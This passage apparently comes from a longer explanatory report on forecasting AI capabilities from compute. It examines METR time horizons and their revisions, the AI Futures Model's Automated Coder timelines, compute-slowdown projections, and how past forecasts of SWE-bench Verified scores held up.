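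This range matters for mapping compute to scores because two companies could report the same total compute for very different models. In a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, RL would use 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP if it took 4% of the total and 5 × 10²⁵ if it took half. That is over 12 times as much RL compute, while pre-training compute falls by only a factor of 1.9.

### Compute spent on the answer

Models also use compute when they answer. Developers choose how many tokens a reasoning model may write, so one trained model can have several scores on the same test.

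METR's evaluation of GPT-5 measured how time horizons change with the number of tokens a model can use. A time horizon is METR's estimate of the length of task, in human expert time, that a model completes with a stated success rate. GPT-4o's time horizon levelled off at roughly ten minutes, while GPT-5's reached more than two hours at the largest token budget. GPT-4o needed, if anything, slightly fewer tokens for ten-minute tasks, but no token budget would have been enough for it to do two-hour tasks.

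A hypothetical benchmark of 100 tasks shows why extra reasoning eventually stops raising scores. Suppose a model always solves 20 tasks, has a 10% chance per attempt of solving each of 30 others, and never solves the remaining 50. It can recognise a correct solution when it finds one. Suppose RL then gives it a 10% chance per attempt on 30 of the 50 tasks it could never solve.

| Attempts per task | Expected score before RL | Expected score after RL |
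|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 26% |
| 10 | 40% | 59% |
| 100 | 50% | 80% |

The two versions' scores are almost the same with one attempt but 30 points apart with 100, so a score based on only a few attempts can leave out most of the improvement from training.

Epoch AI describes the trade-off similarly. When a model can solve a task by reasoning longer, extra inference compute often costs less than extra RL. RL can also let a model do tasks that it previously could not do with any amount of reasoning. Epoch AI cautions that data on RL scaling are limited and that companies have probably become much more efficient at RL since o1 and o3. It also notes that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls quickly over time.

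Inference compute therefore can't be converted into training compute at a fixed rate. The rate depends on how hard the task is, and near the edge of a model's ability, no amount of inference compute can replace more training compute. A forecaster can still forecast the score at a stated token budget or cost per task and compare it only with results under the same limit. Published scores often come from the highest setting, which would make progress look faster than it was if the forecast assumed a lower limit.

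### When developers don't publish their compute

All of these fits need compute figures, which leading developers rarely publish. Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, points out that the companies know how much compute trained each model and could publish it immediately. Outsiders often depend on passing remarks. Simon Willison's blog quotes a correction that Anthropic sent to the writer Ethan Mollick, saying that Claude 3.7 Sonnet would not count as a 10²⁶ FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. The correction gives an upper limit on the model's training compute but no estimate of it.

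When a developer discloses its chips and training time, Epoch AI multiplies the hours by the chips' peak speed and by the share of that speed the run probably achieved. It assumes 15% to 35% for pre-training and 5% to 20% for RL, because RL spends much of its time generating answers, which uses the chips less efficiently. R1-Zero used 100,000 GPU-hours on chips with a peak of about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, which would be 3.6 × 10²³ FLOP at full speed. At 5% to 20% of peak, the total is between 1.8 × 10²² and 7.1 × 10²² FLOP, a fourfold range for one of the better documented runs. If the 3.75% is RL's share of chip time, as the round number of GPU-hours suggests, its share of the operations could be anywhere from 0.5% to 5%.

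Fits for frontier models therefore rest on few points, many of them estimates, and noise in those estimates tends to flatten the fitted slope. Zhang and colleagues applied their method to leading models with known compute. Scores clearly rose with compute on GPQA Diamond, but not on MATH Level 5 or a mock version of AIME. Denain's earlier data showed scores rising with compute on MATH Level 5. Reasoning models may have broken that trend by reaching very high mathematics scores at many levels of pre-training compute, but with so few points, noise could also account for part of the change.

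According to Radar Digital, Anthropic has also said that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, including some that set performance records. Kaplan attributes this to fast progress in algorithms. Someone who assumed that record scores require record training compute would have overestimated the compute used to train the record-setting models.

Some companies have started to publish loss instead. OpenAI released figures for 13 models in November 2026, and Anthropic followed in December. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR researcher who considers loss a much better measure than compute, because a large part of the recent acceleration comes from using compute more efficiently. Loss reflects that efficiency, so nobody has to estimate it separately. But each company measures loss on its own code, so outsiders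 can compare how fast loss falls at different companies but not the loss levels themselves. oaoage also reports Anthropic's warning that choices about training and test format can shift the numbers.

Cotra and Denain (2026) found in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI's loss has fallen by 0.156 a year since early 2026, about seven times faster than the 0.022 a year from 2022 through 2025. Measures of capability have not accelerated as much, according to Radar Digital, and researchers disagree about why. A mapping from loss to score fitted to OpenAI's models up to 2025 would therefore probably have overestimated the scores of its 2026 models.

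## How do timeline models turn effective compute into a time horizon?

The AI Futures Model forecasts when AI will be able to do all the programming at a leading AI company. It measures progress by METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI completes with a stated success rate, instead of by a percentage score. The model takes an estimate of how much effective compute each doubling of the horizon requires and a horizon assumed to be long enough for the milestone, then calculates when developers will have enough effective compute to reach that horizon. Measurements so far do not show whether later doublings will require less effective compute than earlier ones, and this uncertainty alone can shift the forecast by about twenty years.

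### How METR measures a time horizon

METR proposed the time horizon measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). METR hires skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times them. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, so times of two and eight hours give a length of four hours. If nobody has a successful time for a task, a researcher estimates its length. AI agents then attempt each task several times, and METR scores each attempt as a pass or a fail.

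For each AI model, METR fits a sigmoid to these results. The formula, which METR (2026) explains in a note on its modelling choices, amounts to

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)ᵏ)

where t is the length of the task, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. A model with a horizon of four hours has an even chance on a four-hour task. Its 80% horizon, the length at which it succeeds four times in five, is h × (1/4)^(1/k). That is one hour if k is 1, but only 15 minutes if k is 0.5.

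The horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long the AI works on it. Agents are usually several times faster than people at the tasks they can do.

Modellers like time horizons because, unlike percentage scores, they have no upper limit. GPT-2, which managed tasks of a few seconds, fits on the same scale as models that can do a day's work. Time horizons have also risen in a fairly straight line on a log scale, doubling about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Forecasters can also express a milestone in hours. They can at least argue about how long the tasks would have to be for AI to replace a team of programmers, whereas nobody knows what percentage on a mathematics test would mean that it can.

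The scale applies mainly to software work with a clear test of success. In January 2026, one of the measure's main authors reported that horizons for tasks that involve seeing and using a computer screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software tasks (METR, 2026). OpenAI found that models' success on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance programming jobs, did not correlate with a job's price, which should roughly follow the hours it takes.

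### How far to trust the measurements

METR released version 1.1 of its measurements in January 2026, with 228 tasks instead of 170. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed the definition or estimated length of 53 others. The table gives METR's old and new 50% horizons for some of the models it remeasured.

| Model | Original version | Version 1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes | −35% |
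| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes | −57% |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes | +11% |

The estimated time horizons of older models fell and those of newer models rose, which shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131, even though the models themselves had not changed. Uncertainty about a single model is even larger, with a 95% interval of 170 to 729 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5.

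In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, a penalty on steep curves (regularization) that made every curve a little too flat. Removing the penalty cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and changed those of earlier models less.

Choices of this kind affect the longest horizons most, because the suite has few long tasks. Version 1.1 has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, none longer than 30 hours, and METR had timed people on only five of them. Much of the roughly 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from the assumed shape of the curve. METR showed this by changing the data so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although this strictly improved the model's performance, its fitted horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because occasional failures on very easy tasks had made the fitted sigmoid shallower, and a shallower curve reaches 50% at a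 longer task length.

METR found that other reasonable curves lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizons by up to 100%. Using only METR's private tasks reduced Opus 4.6's horizon to 7 hours and 11 minutes. The longest tasks are also probably shorter than estimated, because an extreme estimate is more likely to be too high than too low. METR's rough correction for this would cut the horizons of leading models by about 30%, but METR could not rule out any reduction from 0% to 60%.

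In May 2026, METR added a notice to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the version 1.1 tasks. A November update, which appears in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, added much longer tasks. According to Faisal (2026), *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

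These long horizons are for tasks whose success is easy to check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR also gave models more open-ended tasks. One was to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff did not consider any of the results useful.

METR's formula assumes that a task's difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time it takes a human. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped that assumption and re-estimated the horizons of 26 AIs on the 228 tasks. Difficulty barely changed between 2 and 30 minutes and rose almost linearly elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. In METR's data, leading models crossed the 2-to-30-minute range between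 2023 and early 2025. Some of the fast growth in those years may therefore come from how little difficulty changes across that range, and extending that growth to longer tasks would overestimate future horizons.

### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project, the research group that wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, released the AI Futures Model in December 2025. The model's main coding milestone is the Automated Coder (AC), the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

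The designers could have extended METR's trend by date until it reached a long enough horizon. They related the horizon to effective compute instead, because the inputs to AI progress will not keep growing at the same rate. Investment, chips or energy may run short, which would slow the trend, and AI may speed up its own development, which would bend it upwards. The calculation needs three judgements about the horizon:

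1. The present doubling time. The median estimate was initially 5.5 months. Multiplying it by the current growth rate of effective compute gives the cost of one doubling. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, a doubling costs 0.46 OOMs.
2. The doubling difficulty growth factor, g, which is the cost of each doubling divided by the cost of the one before. If g is 1, every doubling costs the same. If g is 0.9, each costs 10% less than the last.
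3. The horizon that an Automated Coder needs. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the designers and a former OpenAI researcher, initially put this at three years of human work at 80% reliability.

If the next doubling costs d OOMs, then n doublings cost

d + dg + dg² + … + dgⁿ⁻¹ = d × (1 − gⁿ) / (1 − g)

for any g other than 1. When g is below 1, this sum never exceeds d/(1 − g), however many doublings it includes. The horizon therefore becomes infinite at a finite amount of effective compute. The total at which the curve reaches the required horizon is the effective compute needed for an Automated Coder. The rest of the model projects training compute, software progress and the automation of research, and finds the date when effective compute reaches that total.

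The table shows why past data only weakly constrain g. Both invented curves give a horizon of about 4 minutes three OOMs ago and 4 hours today. On the constant curve, every doubling of the horizon takes 0.5 OOMs of effective compute, while on the shrinking curve the next doubling takes 0.34 OOMs and each later one takes 10% less than the one before.

| Effective compute, compared with today | Horizon, constant cost | Horizon, shrinking cost |
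|---|---|---|
| 3 OOMs less | 4 minutes | 4 minutes |
| 2 OOMs less | 15 minutes | 11 minutes |
| 1 OOM less | 1 hour | 44 minutes |
| Today | 4 hours | 4 hours |
| 1 OOM more | 16 hours | 40 hours |
| 2 OOMs more | 64 hours | 1,360 hours (8 months of work) |
| 3 OOMs more | 256 hours | 5 million hours (2,500 years of work) |

For the past models, the two curves never differ by more than a factor of about 1.4. METR's confidence intervals have usually extended to about a factor of two on either side, so its measurements are too imprecise to distinguish the curves. One OOM ahead, the predictions differ by a factor of 2.5. If an Automated Coder needs a horizon of one working year (about 2,000 hours), the constant curve reaches that after 4.5 OOMs and the shrinking curve after 2.1, which would take 4.5 years and a little over two years at tenfold growth a year.

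The milestone dates from the real model are just as sensitive. In METR's limitations note, changing g can move the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2050. One forum user who set g to 1 and left the other settings alone got 2042. Kokotajlo got 2034 with g at 1 and his own values for the other settings, five years later than with his preferred g. Both used the same g, so the eight-year difference between their dates comes from the other parameters.

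The argument that each doubling of the time horizon will take less effective compute than the last is theoretical. An AI that outperforms people on tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, which steady exponential growth never reaches. If such an AI is possible, the trend must therefore steepen at some point. In its note, METR accepts that this is a good argument but adds that there is little data on how steep the growth will be.

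The faster growth since 2024 could be an early sign of this steepening. In December 2025, Kokotajlo leaned towards attributing it instead to companies scaling up reinforcement learning, which they had begun doing at about the same time. Other benchmarks had sped up too, although nobody expects them to follow a steepening curve. Companies can't keep expanding reinforcement learning at that pace once it takes up most of their training compute, so growth may fall back towards the older rate. The data he had fit both explanations, which imply different future growth.

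The meaning of a horizon of several years is also unclear. METR's tasks are self-contained, and none involves working with a person over several rounds. According to the limitations note, a three-year horizon could mean completing a three-year project with a manager's usual feedback or with none. The AI Futures Project therefore extrapolates to a hypothetical extension of METR's task suite. A METR researcher objected that AI would need a horizon far shorter than three years of human work for coding to stop being the main bottleneck in research.

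### How the forecast moved in 2026

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026) moved the expected arrival of an Automated Coder earlier. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the present doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and his colleague Eli Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the time horizon an Automated Coder needs from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. His median arrival date moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

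By a rough calculation, the faster doubling brought the forecast forward by about 19 months and the lower requirement by about 6. Starting from an 80% horizon of one hour, reaching three years of work (6,000 hours) takes 12.6 doublings, or 69 months at 5.5 months each. Reaching one year of work takes 11 doublings, or 44 months at 4 months each. Part of the faster doubling came from METR's switch to version 1.1, so a new set of tasks helped bring the forecast forward.

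By August the designers were less confident in the horizon as a guide. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) called its weaknesses huge. Nobody knew which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite horizon does, and people strongly disagreed about g. They added two other ways to estimate the effective compute needed to reach an Automated Coder.

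Their preferred method uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no speed-up, so they extrapolate the excess over 1. Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current uplift of 2, an excess that doubles every five months, and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. The excess has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months, and points to mid-2028.

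This estimate depends on how much AI currently speeds up work, which is hard to measure. Engineers at Anthropic reported an average speed-up of 4x in an April survey, while an earlier METR study found 1.04x to 1.2x and warned that its figures were probably too low. Kokotajlo treated 1.04x as roughly a lower bound. Starting from 1.04x, the excess over 1 needs 8.9 doublings, which delays the date by nearly two years, to about spring 2030. Plausible changes to g cause a delay of more than a decade, so the uplift method is much less sensitive to its weakest input.

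The other method uses the annual revenue of the leading AI company, which had grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The designers extend this relationship to the revenue they think an Automated Coder would bring in. Kokotajlo found that all three methods gave him nearly the same date and took this as some reason for more confidence. But he chose the parameters for all three, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The designers acknowledge that they may have unconsciously picked values that confirmed their existing views.

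The August version also treats the ECI as a straight line in the logarithm of effective compute. The designers fixed the line using the current index, 161, and its current growth rate, 15 points a year. Each order of magnitude of effective compute therefore adds 15 points if effective compute grows tenfold a year, or 7.5 points if it grows a hundredfold.

The forecast moved again three months later, after METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated on 5 November how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic's internal capability index rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 points a year afterwards, according to the Chinese news report *前OpenAI研究员改口* (凤凰网, 2026). That is 1.9 times as fast, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current speed-up.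 Anthropic removed from the public version most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check that guess.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated from METR's figures that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even the most aggressive of their August forecasts, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up that large by November 2026. They then discarded every simulation that did not match the observation. In the remaining simulations, the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027. This milestone comes after the Automated Coder, and is reached when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human ones.

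They also required simulations to have a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026. This moved the predicted dates later, because the speed-up had evidently been growing more slowly than in most of the remaining simulations. After weighing several methods, they all concluded that this milestone would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. The update relied mainly on the measured pace of research rather than on the time horizon.

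### What happens to the horizon if compute growth slows?

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, derived a simpler rule, that the horizon's growth rate is proportional to the growth rate of compute. They start from two equations. Let Y be the time horizon, C the compute used for training, A software efficiency, and E the compute used for research experiments. Then

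Y = F(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

The first equation makes the horizon some function F of effective compute. In the second, more experiments speed up software progress, and β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as software improves. The derivation has three steps:

1. Let γ be the percentage by which the horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1%. The growth rate of the horizon is then γ times the sum of the growth rates of C and A.
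2. The growth rate of A is proportional to E^λ / A^β. It can be steady only if the top and bottom of that fraction grow equally fast, so A grows λ/β times as fast as E.
3. If training and experiments keep the same shares of a company's research compute, C and E both grow at the rate of the total, g_total. Therefore

growth rate of horizon = γ × (1 + λ/β) × g_total

From 2019 to 2025, the horizon and total research compute both grew at roughly constant rates. Under the equation, γ must then also have been constant, so the horizon is proportional to effective compute raised to the power γ. In the AI Futures Model, this is the case where every doubling of the horizon takes the same number of OOMs of effective compute. Whitfill and colleagues estimate γ at 0.454, so each doubling takes log₁₀(2)/0.454, or 0.66, OOMs.

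They also quote an estimate of 0.95 for λ/β at OpenAI. With these values, a company whose research compute quadruples every year doubles its horizon about every 7 months. If compute only doubles every year, half the growth rate on a log scale, the horizon doubles about every 14 months.

One test of whether γ is constant compares models within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, where the training method is nearly the same and compute varies. After allowing for differences in level between models and benchmarks, a straight line with one shared slope explained 91% of the remaining variation in log horizon. Using scaled compute instead of raw compute raised this to 95%. Most of these horizons were estimated from other benchmarks, and the curves levelled off slightly at the top. The result is consistent with a constant γ, but two families are too few to establish it.

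Whitfill and colleagues then used OpenAI's spending projections, which imply slower compute growth from about 2028. Under these projections, a one-month horizon at 50% reliability arrives in 2033 instead of 2029, the date given by the simple trend. At 80% reliability, it arrives seven years later than the simple trend gives. Longer horizons and higher reliability are delayed more because models reach them later, so a greater share of the progress happens during the slow period. If each doubling of the horizon requires more compute than the last, as the levelling off may indicate, the delays grow further. A one-week horizon at 50% reliability is then delayed by seven years instead of two.

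The derivation assumes that only experiment compute limits software research, so adding human or AI researchers does not speed it up. This rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI researchers improve AI software faster and faster without more chips. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is contestable and that their model would stop applying once such a feedback loop began. When they included human staff as a second input, halving compute growth cut horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. That calculation used the past growth of OpenAI's staff, about 1.6-fold a year, but the number of automated researchers could grow much faster.

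METR's November findings are evidence against the assumption. METR judged that changes in the growth of training compute could not explain the faster progress at Anthropic, and guessed that most of the extra speed came from AI. If so, the assumption was already false there in 2026, and a fall in compute growth would probably slow progress less than Whitfill and colleagues predict. How much less is uncertain, because the supporting evidence is among the material that Anthropic removed.

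### Effective compute already contains a measure of capability

All these mappings have a circularity, which the AI Futures Model acknowledges. Software efficiency compares how much compute different methods need to reach the same capability, so calculating it, or effective compute, requires first choosing a measure of capability.

Suppose a new model uses 10²⁶ FLOP and has a time horizon of 8 hours, and a developer using the old methods would have needed 10²⁷ FLOP to reach 8 hours. The new model's software efficiency is then 10 and its effective compute is 10²⁷ FLOP. Reading the horizon for 10²⁷ FLOP off the curve for the old methods gives exactly 8 hours, because the effective compute was calculated from that horizon.

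The same problem can make two estimates seem to confirm each other. The AI Futures Model estimates GPT-5's effective compute at 10,000 times GPT-4's, or 4 OOMs more. Between the March 2023 version of GPT-4 and GPT-5, METR's 50% horizon rose from 3.5 to 214 minutes, which is 5.9 doublings. Each doubling therefore took 0.67 OOMs, almost exactly the 0.66 that Whitfill and colleagues found. But the model estimates effective compute by relating it to the time horizon, so the 10,000 is not an independent measurement. METR's original horizons for the same two models would give 0.86 OOMs per doubling.

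The choice of metric can also determine whether the trend is a straight line. If a forecaster defines effective compute by the time horizon, and each doubling took the same amount of effective compute under the old methods, then by definition each doubling will take that amount for every later model. Defining effective compute by the ECI, as the August version does, allows the horizon to grow faster or slower than a straight line. No metric is clearly the right one, and Fithian's result is an example of the unequal steps that Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, finds in all measures of AI capability. So an apparent fall in the effective compute needed per doubling may reflect the chosen metric as much as AI itself.

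METR's simpler timeline model avoids the horizon, but not the measurement problem. It has 8 parameters instead of the AI Futures Model's 33, and assumes that software efficiency was growing fivefold a year in January 2026. The share of AI research tasks that AI can do, f, is a sigmoid in the logarithm of effective compute:

f = 1 / (1 + (E_half / effective compute)ᵛ)

where E_half is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks, and v sets how fast automation rises. The plausible values of v are such that going from 50% to 73% takes between 4.5 and 67 times as much effective compute. The note still lists how to measure algorithmic progress as one of the two main uncertainties in any timeline forecast, along with how effective compute relates to the automation of real tasks.

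Several parts of these models can be tested despite the circularity. Forecasts of raw training compute can be checked without measuring capability. Within one model family, software efficiency is nearly constant, so it cancels out. The slope that Whitfill and colleagues measured is therefore a real finding about compute, and researchers could repeat the test on newer families.

A forecaster can also define effective compute with one metric and predict a different one. If the ECI defines effective compute, the model's predictions of time horizon, coding uplift and company revenue can be wrong, because none of these is part of the definition. Such links between metrics may be unstable. One forum analyst fitted the logarithm of the time horizon to an index built from ten benchmarks, and adding data for one model, Gemini 3.1, changed the results substantially.

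The models also differ in what they predict when input growth changes. While compute and software efficiency both grow at steady rates, a forecaster who overestimates the growth of effective compute also overestimates how much of it each doubling of the time horizon takes. These errors cancel and the predicted dates hardly change, so a good short-term forecast is little evidence that the mapping from effective compute to time horizon is right. The errors stop cancelling when growth changes. If compute growth halved for a few years, horizon growth would also halve under the rule from Whitfill and colleagues, but it would slow less in a model where AI does much of the research.

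## Have forecasts of benchmark scores held up against later models?

Published forecasts have been roughly right about the pace of progress, but have missed by 6 to 22 percentage points on a coding benchmark and by about a factor of two on the time horizon. The misses often came from a change in the relationship between general ability and scores, or from better elicitation (testers getting more out of the models). Errors in predicting compute did not cause them, because the forecasts either took compute as given or used release dates instead. In the fullest comparison of methods, release date predicted the best scores at a given time better than training compute did.

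### Six routes to a score

*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) compared six ways to predict the best score at a given time. Two fit a sigmoid directly to either scaled compute or release date. The other four first use a straight line to predict a general measure of capability from compute or date, then use a sigmoid to convert that measure into a score.

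They tried two measures of capability. One was the first principal component of a model's benchmark scores, which Ruan and colleagues interpret as general ability. The other was the model's Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and choose the better one. Almost every leading model has an Elo rating, and the ratings have no maximum, but a rating is meaningful only relative to those of other models on the site.

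For example, suppose the best Elo rating is 1300 today and rises by 75 points a year, and the logit of a benchmark score is (Elo − 1400)/50. The best model then scores 12% today, 38% in a year and 73% in two years.

The back-test used 38 open models and six benchmarks from the Open LLM Leaderboard, including MMLU-Pro and MATH Level 5. Pimpale and colleagues sorted the models by release date into four groups of about equal size. They fitted each method to the first group and predicted the second, then fitted it to the first two and predicted the third, and so on. They counted errors only for frontier models, which no earlier model had outscored (or, for forecasts based on compute, no model with less compute). The table gives the root-mean-square error, which weights large misses more heavily, in percentage points.

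| Route to the score | Starting from compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through Elo | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Through the first principal component | 10.5 | 8.2 |

Compute predicted scores slightly better than date on the direct route, but date did better on both two-step routes and gave the lowest error overall. The error was highest when Elo was predicted from compute. Elo converted into scores well, with an error of 8.0 points across all models, so the problem was probably the line from compute to Elo. That line extrapolated badly even though it had fitted the known frontier models closely (R² of at least 0.91).

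The ranking of the routes is only suggestive, because there were few frontier models and some test periods lasted only two months. Some of the data also look wrong. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B scores 1% on MATH Level 5, while its predecessor, Qwen2 72B, scores 38%. The most likely explanation is a fault in how the leaderboard marked the answers, which would add error to every route.

### Why release date can beat compute

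Pimpale and colleagues suggest that release date captures two trends, because newer frontier models tend to have more compute and better training recipes. Compute alone doesn't capture the better recipes. Their data include Llama 2 70B, released in July 2023, and Llama 3 8B, released nine months later. Llama 2 70B was trained with about 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP and Llama 3 8B with about 7.2 × 10²³, but the chat version of Llama 2 70B scored 24% on MMLU-Pro and Llama 3 8B scored 36%.

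Release date predicts scores much less well for models away from the frontier. Across all the models, a sigmoid on date had an error of 14.6 points, compared with 10.2 for compute. For example, Qwen2.5 72B and Llama 3.2 1B both came out in September 2024 but scored 56% and 17% on MMLU-Pro. Compute is therefore a better predictor of an individual model's score, though date may better predict the record score.

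The back-test also made compute look more useful than it would be in a real forecast, because Pimpale and colleagues knew how much compute each hidden model had used. Someone forecasting the best score of 2028 would have to predict the compute first, and any error in that prediction would add to the error in the table.

These results are awkward for timeline models, which forecast how compute will grow over time. A rule based on date alone predicts the same score for every compute forecast, so it can't help choose between them. The rule works only while compute and training recipes keep improving at their past rates.

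Suppose the best score on a test is 50% today, its logit has risen by 1 a year, and compute has grown by 0.6 OOMs a year. One rule predicts the score from the date alone, and another from compute alone. A third adds 0.65 logits per OOM of compute, or 0.39 a year, plus 0.61 a year for better recipes. All three fit the past equally well. If compute stops growing for a year, the date rule predicts 73%, the compute rule 50%, and the mixed rule 65%.

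Testing a compute path requires a rule that uses both compute and release date, even though date alone has the better forecasting record so far. Because frontier compute rises with release date, the separate effects of compute and training recipes have to be estimated from other data, such as families of models that share a recipe.

### SWE-bench Verified in January 2026

Pimpale and colleagues then forecast how well AI agents would do on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software bugs from public code repositories. They predicted scores from date through Elo rather than from compute, because companies no longer publish the compute of most leading models. They made two forecasts, because the score depends heavily on the scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and runs it step by step. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 33% of the tasks with their simple scaffold and 62% with the best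 public one.

The simple scaffold gave each model a command line, a Python shell and a file editor, and stopped it after 50 messages or 2 million tokens. The forecast for strong elicitation also used the best results on public leaderboards.

| | Simple scaffold | Strong elicitation |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast for January 2026 | 54% | 87% |
| Best score at about that time | 76.4% | 80.9% |
| Forecast date for reaching 90% | January 2028 | March 2026 |
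| When models reached 90% | By September 2026 | Around spring 2026 |

The 76.4% comes from Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), which gives every model only a command line. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro tied at that score, and GPT-5.2 had 75.8%. The benchmark's own leaderboard, which uses a similar scaffold, had nearly the same top score. *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update* (Willison, 2026) reports that Opus 4.5 led there with 76.8% and GPT-5.2 had 72.8%. The 80.9% is Anthropic's own figure for Opus 4.5. *Anthropic Rolls Out Claude Opus 4.5* (Kanchwala, 2025) compares it with 77.9% for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

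The forecast for the simple scaffold was 22 points too low. The forecast for strong elicitation was 6 points too high, which is less than the typical back-test error of 9.5 points for that route. Its predicted date for reaching 90% was also close. Steel.dev's *SWE-bench Verified* leaderboard lists Claude Mythos, which METR had tested by early May 2026, at 93.9%. With the simple scaffold, models reached 90% at least 16 months earlier than forecast. By 1 September, Vals AI had ten models at or above that level, led by Claude Opus 5 at 97%.

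The biggest surprise was that the scaffold came to matter so little. The forecast gap between the two kinds of elicitation in January 2026 was 33 points, but the actual gap was less than 5. By mid-2026, a model could even score lower with elaborate tools than with simple ones. GPT-5.5 scored 82.6% in Vals AI's command-line test and 76.4% in Codex, OpenAI's own coding product. Developers had probably trained their models to do much of what a good scaffold used to do for them.

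Some of the 22-point miss comes from a difference in test conditions. GPT-5.2 used an average of 2.09 million tokens per task in Vals AI's runs. If both groups counted tokens the same way, the forecasters' limit of 2 million would have cut many of its attempts short. Such limits can have a large effect on scores. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page, scores improved significantly in February 2026 after it upgraded its scaffold and test environments and changed its token limits. But no model appears in both Pimpale and colleagues' tests and Vals AI's, so it is unknown how much of the miss comes from the difference in test conditions.

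The rest of the error probably comes from the mapping between Elo ratings and benchmark scores. Elo ratings measure which chat answers people prefer, which was already a poor guide to how well a model fixes bugs. In the data behind the forecast, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had almost the same Elo rating (1285 and 1284), but they solved 21% and 33% of the tasks. Companies then trained their models heavily on coding with reinforcement learning, which could raise coding scores much more than chat ratings. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that nearly all their data predated reasoning models, so their forecasts might be too low.

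The forecast for strong elicitation may have been too high partly because its sigmoid had a ceiling of 100%. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 had not solved consistently. Reviewers found serious flaws, such as tests that rejected correct fixes, in 59.4% of them, which is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. If no model could pass those tasks, the ceiling would be about 84%, and Opus 4.5 would already have been close to it.

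Later models scored well above 84%, so they must have passed many of the flawed tasks. They may have remembered some of the answers. Every frontier model OpenAI tested could reproduce details of the original problem or its human-written fix for some tasks, and OpenAI found evidence that models were more likely to solve problems they had seen in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. A forecast of 90% could therefore come true on time even if models lacked the coding ability the forecasters had in mind.

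Pimpale and colleagues also predicted that in January 2026 agents would score 55% on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, with the simple scaffold and 66% with strong elicitation. They expected agents to match human experts on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks, around December 2026, with a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033. That interval is so wide that hardly any outcome would contradict the forecast.

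### BIG-Bench at a stated amount of compute

A forecast can also predict the amount of compute needed to reach a score instead of the date, so errors in projecting compute growth don't affect it. Owen's 2023 forecast for Epoch AI did this for human-level performance on BIG-Bench (a score of 80%). Its central estimate was 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP of scaled compute, and it gave models a 90% chance of reaching that score by 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If training compute quadruples every year, those two amounts are about a year and a half apart.

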